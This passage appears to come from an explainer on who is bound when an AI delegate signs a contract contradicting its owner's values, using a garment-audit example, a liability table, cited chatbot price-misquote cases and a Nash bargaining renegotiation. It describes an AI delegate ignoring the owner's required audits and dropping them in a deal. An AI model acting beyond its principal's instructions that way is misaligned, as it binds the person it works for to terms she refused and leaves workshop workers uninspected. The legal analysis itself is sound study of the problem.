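| She required audits, the delegate ignored this, and the supplier didn't know | Usually, if the supplier reasonably relied on the delegate |
| She required audits, the delegate ignored this, and the supplier knew | Probably not |
| She was not bound at first, but took the shirts after learning of the problem | Probably, because she accepted the contract |

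The details differ between countries. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025, but legislators would have to enact them. Cases so far mostly concern sellers whose software quoted the wrong price. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was held liable after its customer-service software promised a fare that the airline didn't want to offer. They also describe a company founder who honoured the prices his software had misquoted. Both businesses had a price policy to compare with the quote. An owner who says that her delegate misjudged her values may have nothing similar to show a court.

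### Why the supplier's reliance deserves protection

Holding the owner to a contract that contradicts her values is often fairer than releasing her. The supplier can't see her instructions, let alone her values. After signing, it may have bought fabric, hired workers and turned away other customers. The owner could have prevented the mistake much more easily by testing her delegate or reading the contract. And if any principal could withdraw by saying that her delegate had the wrong account of her values, suppliers would charge more to deal with delegates or refuse to deal with them at all.

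This argument is weaker if the supplier knew about the mistake. If the owner had told the supplier last month that she would never buy from uninspected workshops, and her delegate then offered to drop inspections, an honest supplier would check with her. A supplier that rushed to sign would be taking advantage of the mistake rather than relying on what she appeared to want.

Even when the contract binds the principal, she can ask to change it. The signed contract, with the full discount and no audits, is worth 0.3 to her and 0.5 to the supplier, and other contracts would be better for both. If they renegotiate under Nash's bargaining rule, with the signed contract staying in force if talks fail, they agree on about 71% of the audits and no discount, which is worth 0.5 to her and 0.64 to the supplier. She recovers half of the 0.4 she lost, while the supplier ends up better off than if her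 delegate had made no mistake. A right to exchange the discount for audits would have let her recover the full 0.4, which is a reason to negotiate that right before anyone knows whether she will need it.

The people in the workshops have no say in either version. Under the renegotiated contract, 29% of the workshops still go uninspected, and nobody inspects the rest until the owner notices the error and the supplier agrees to the change.
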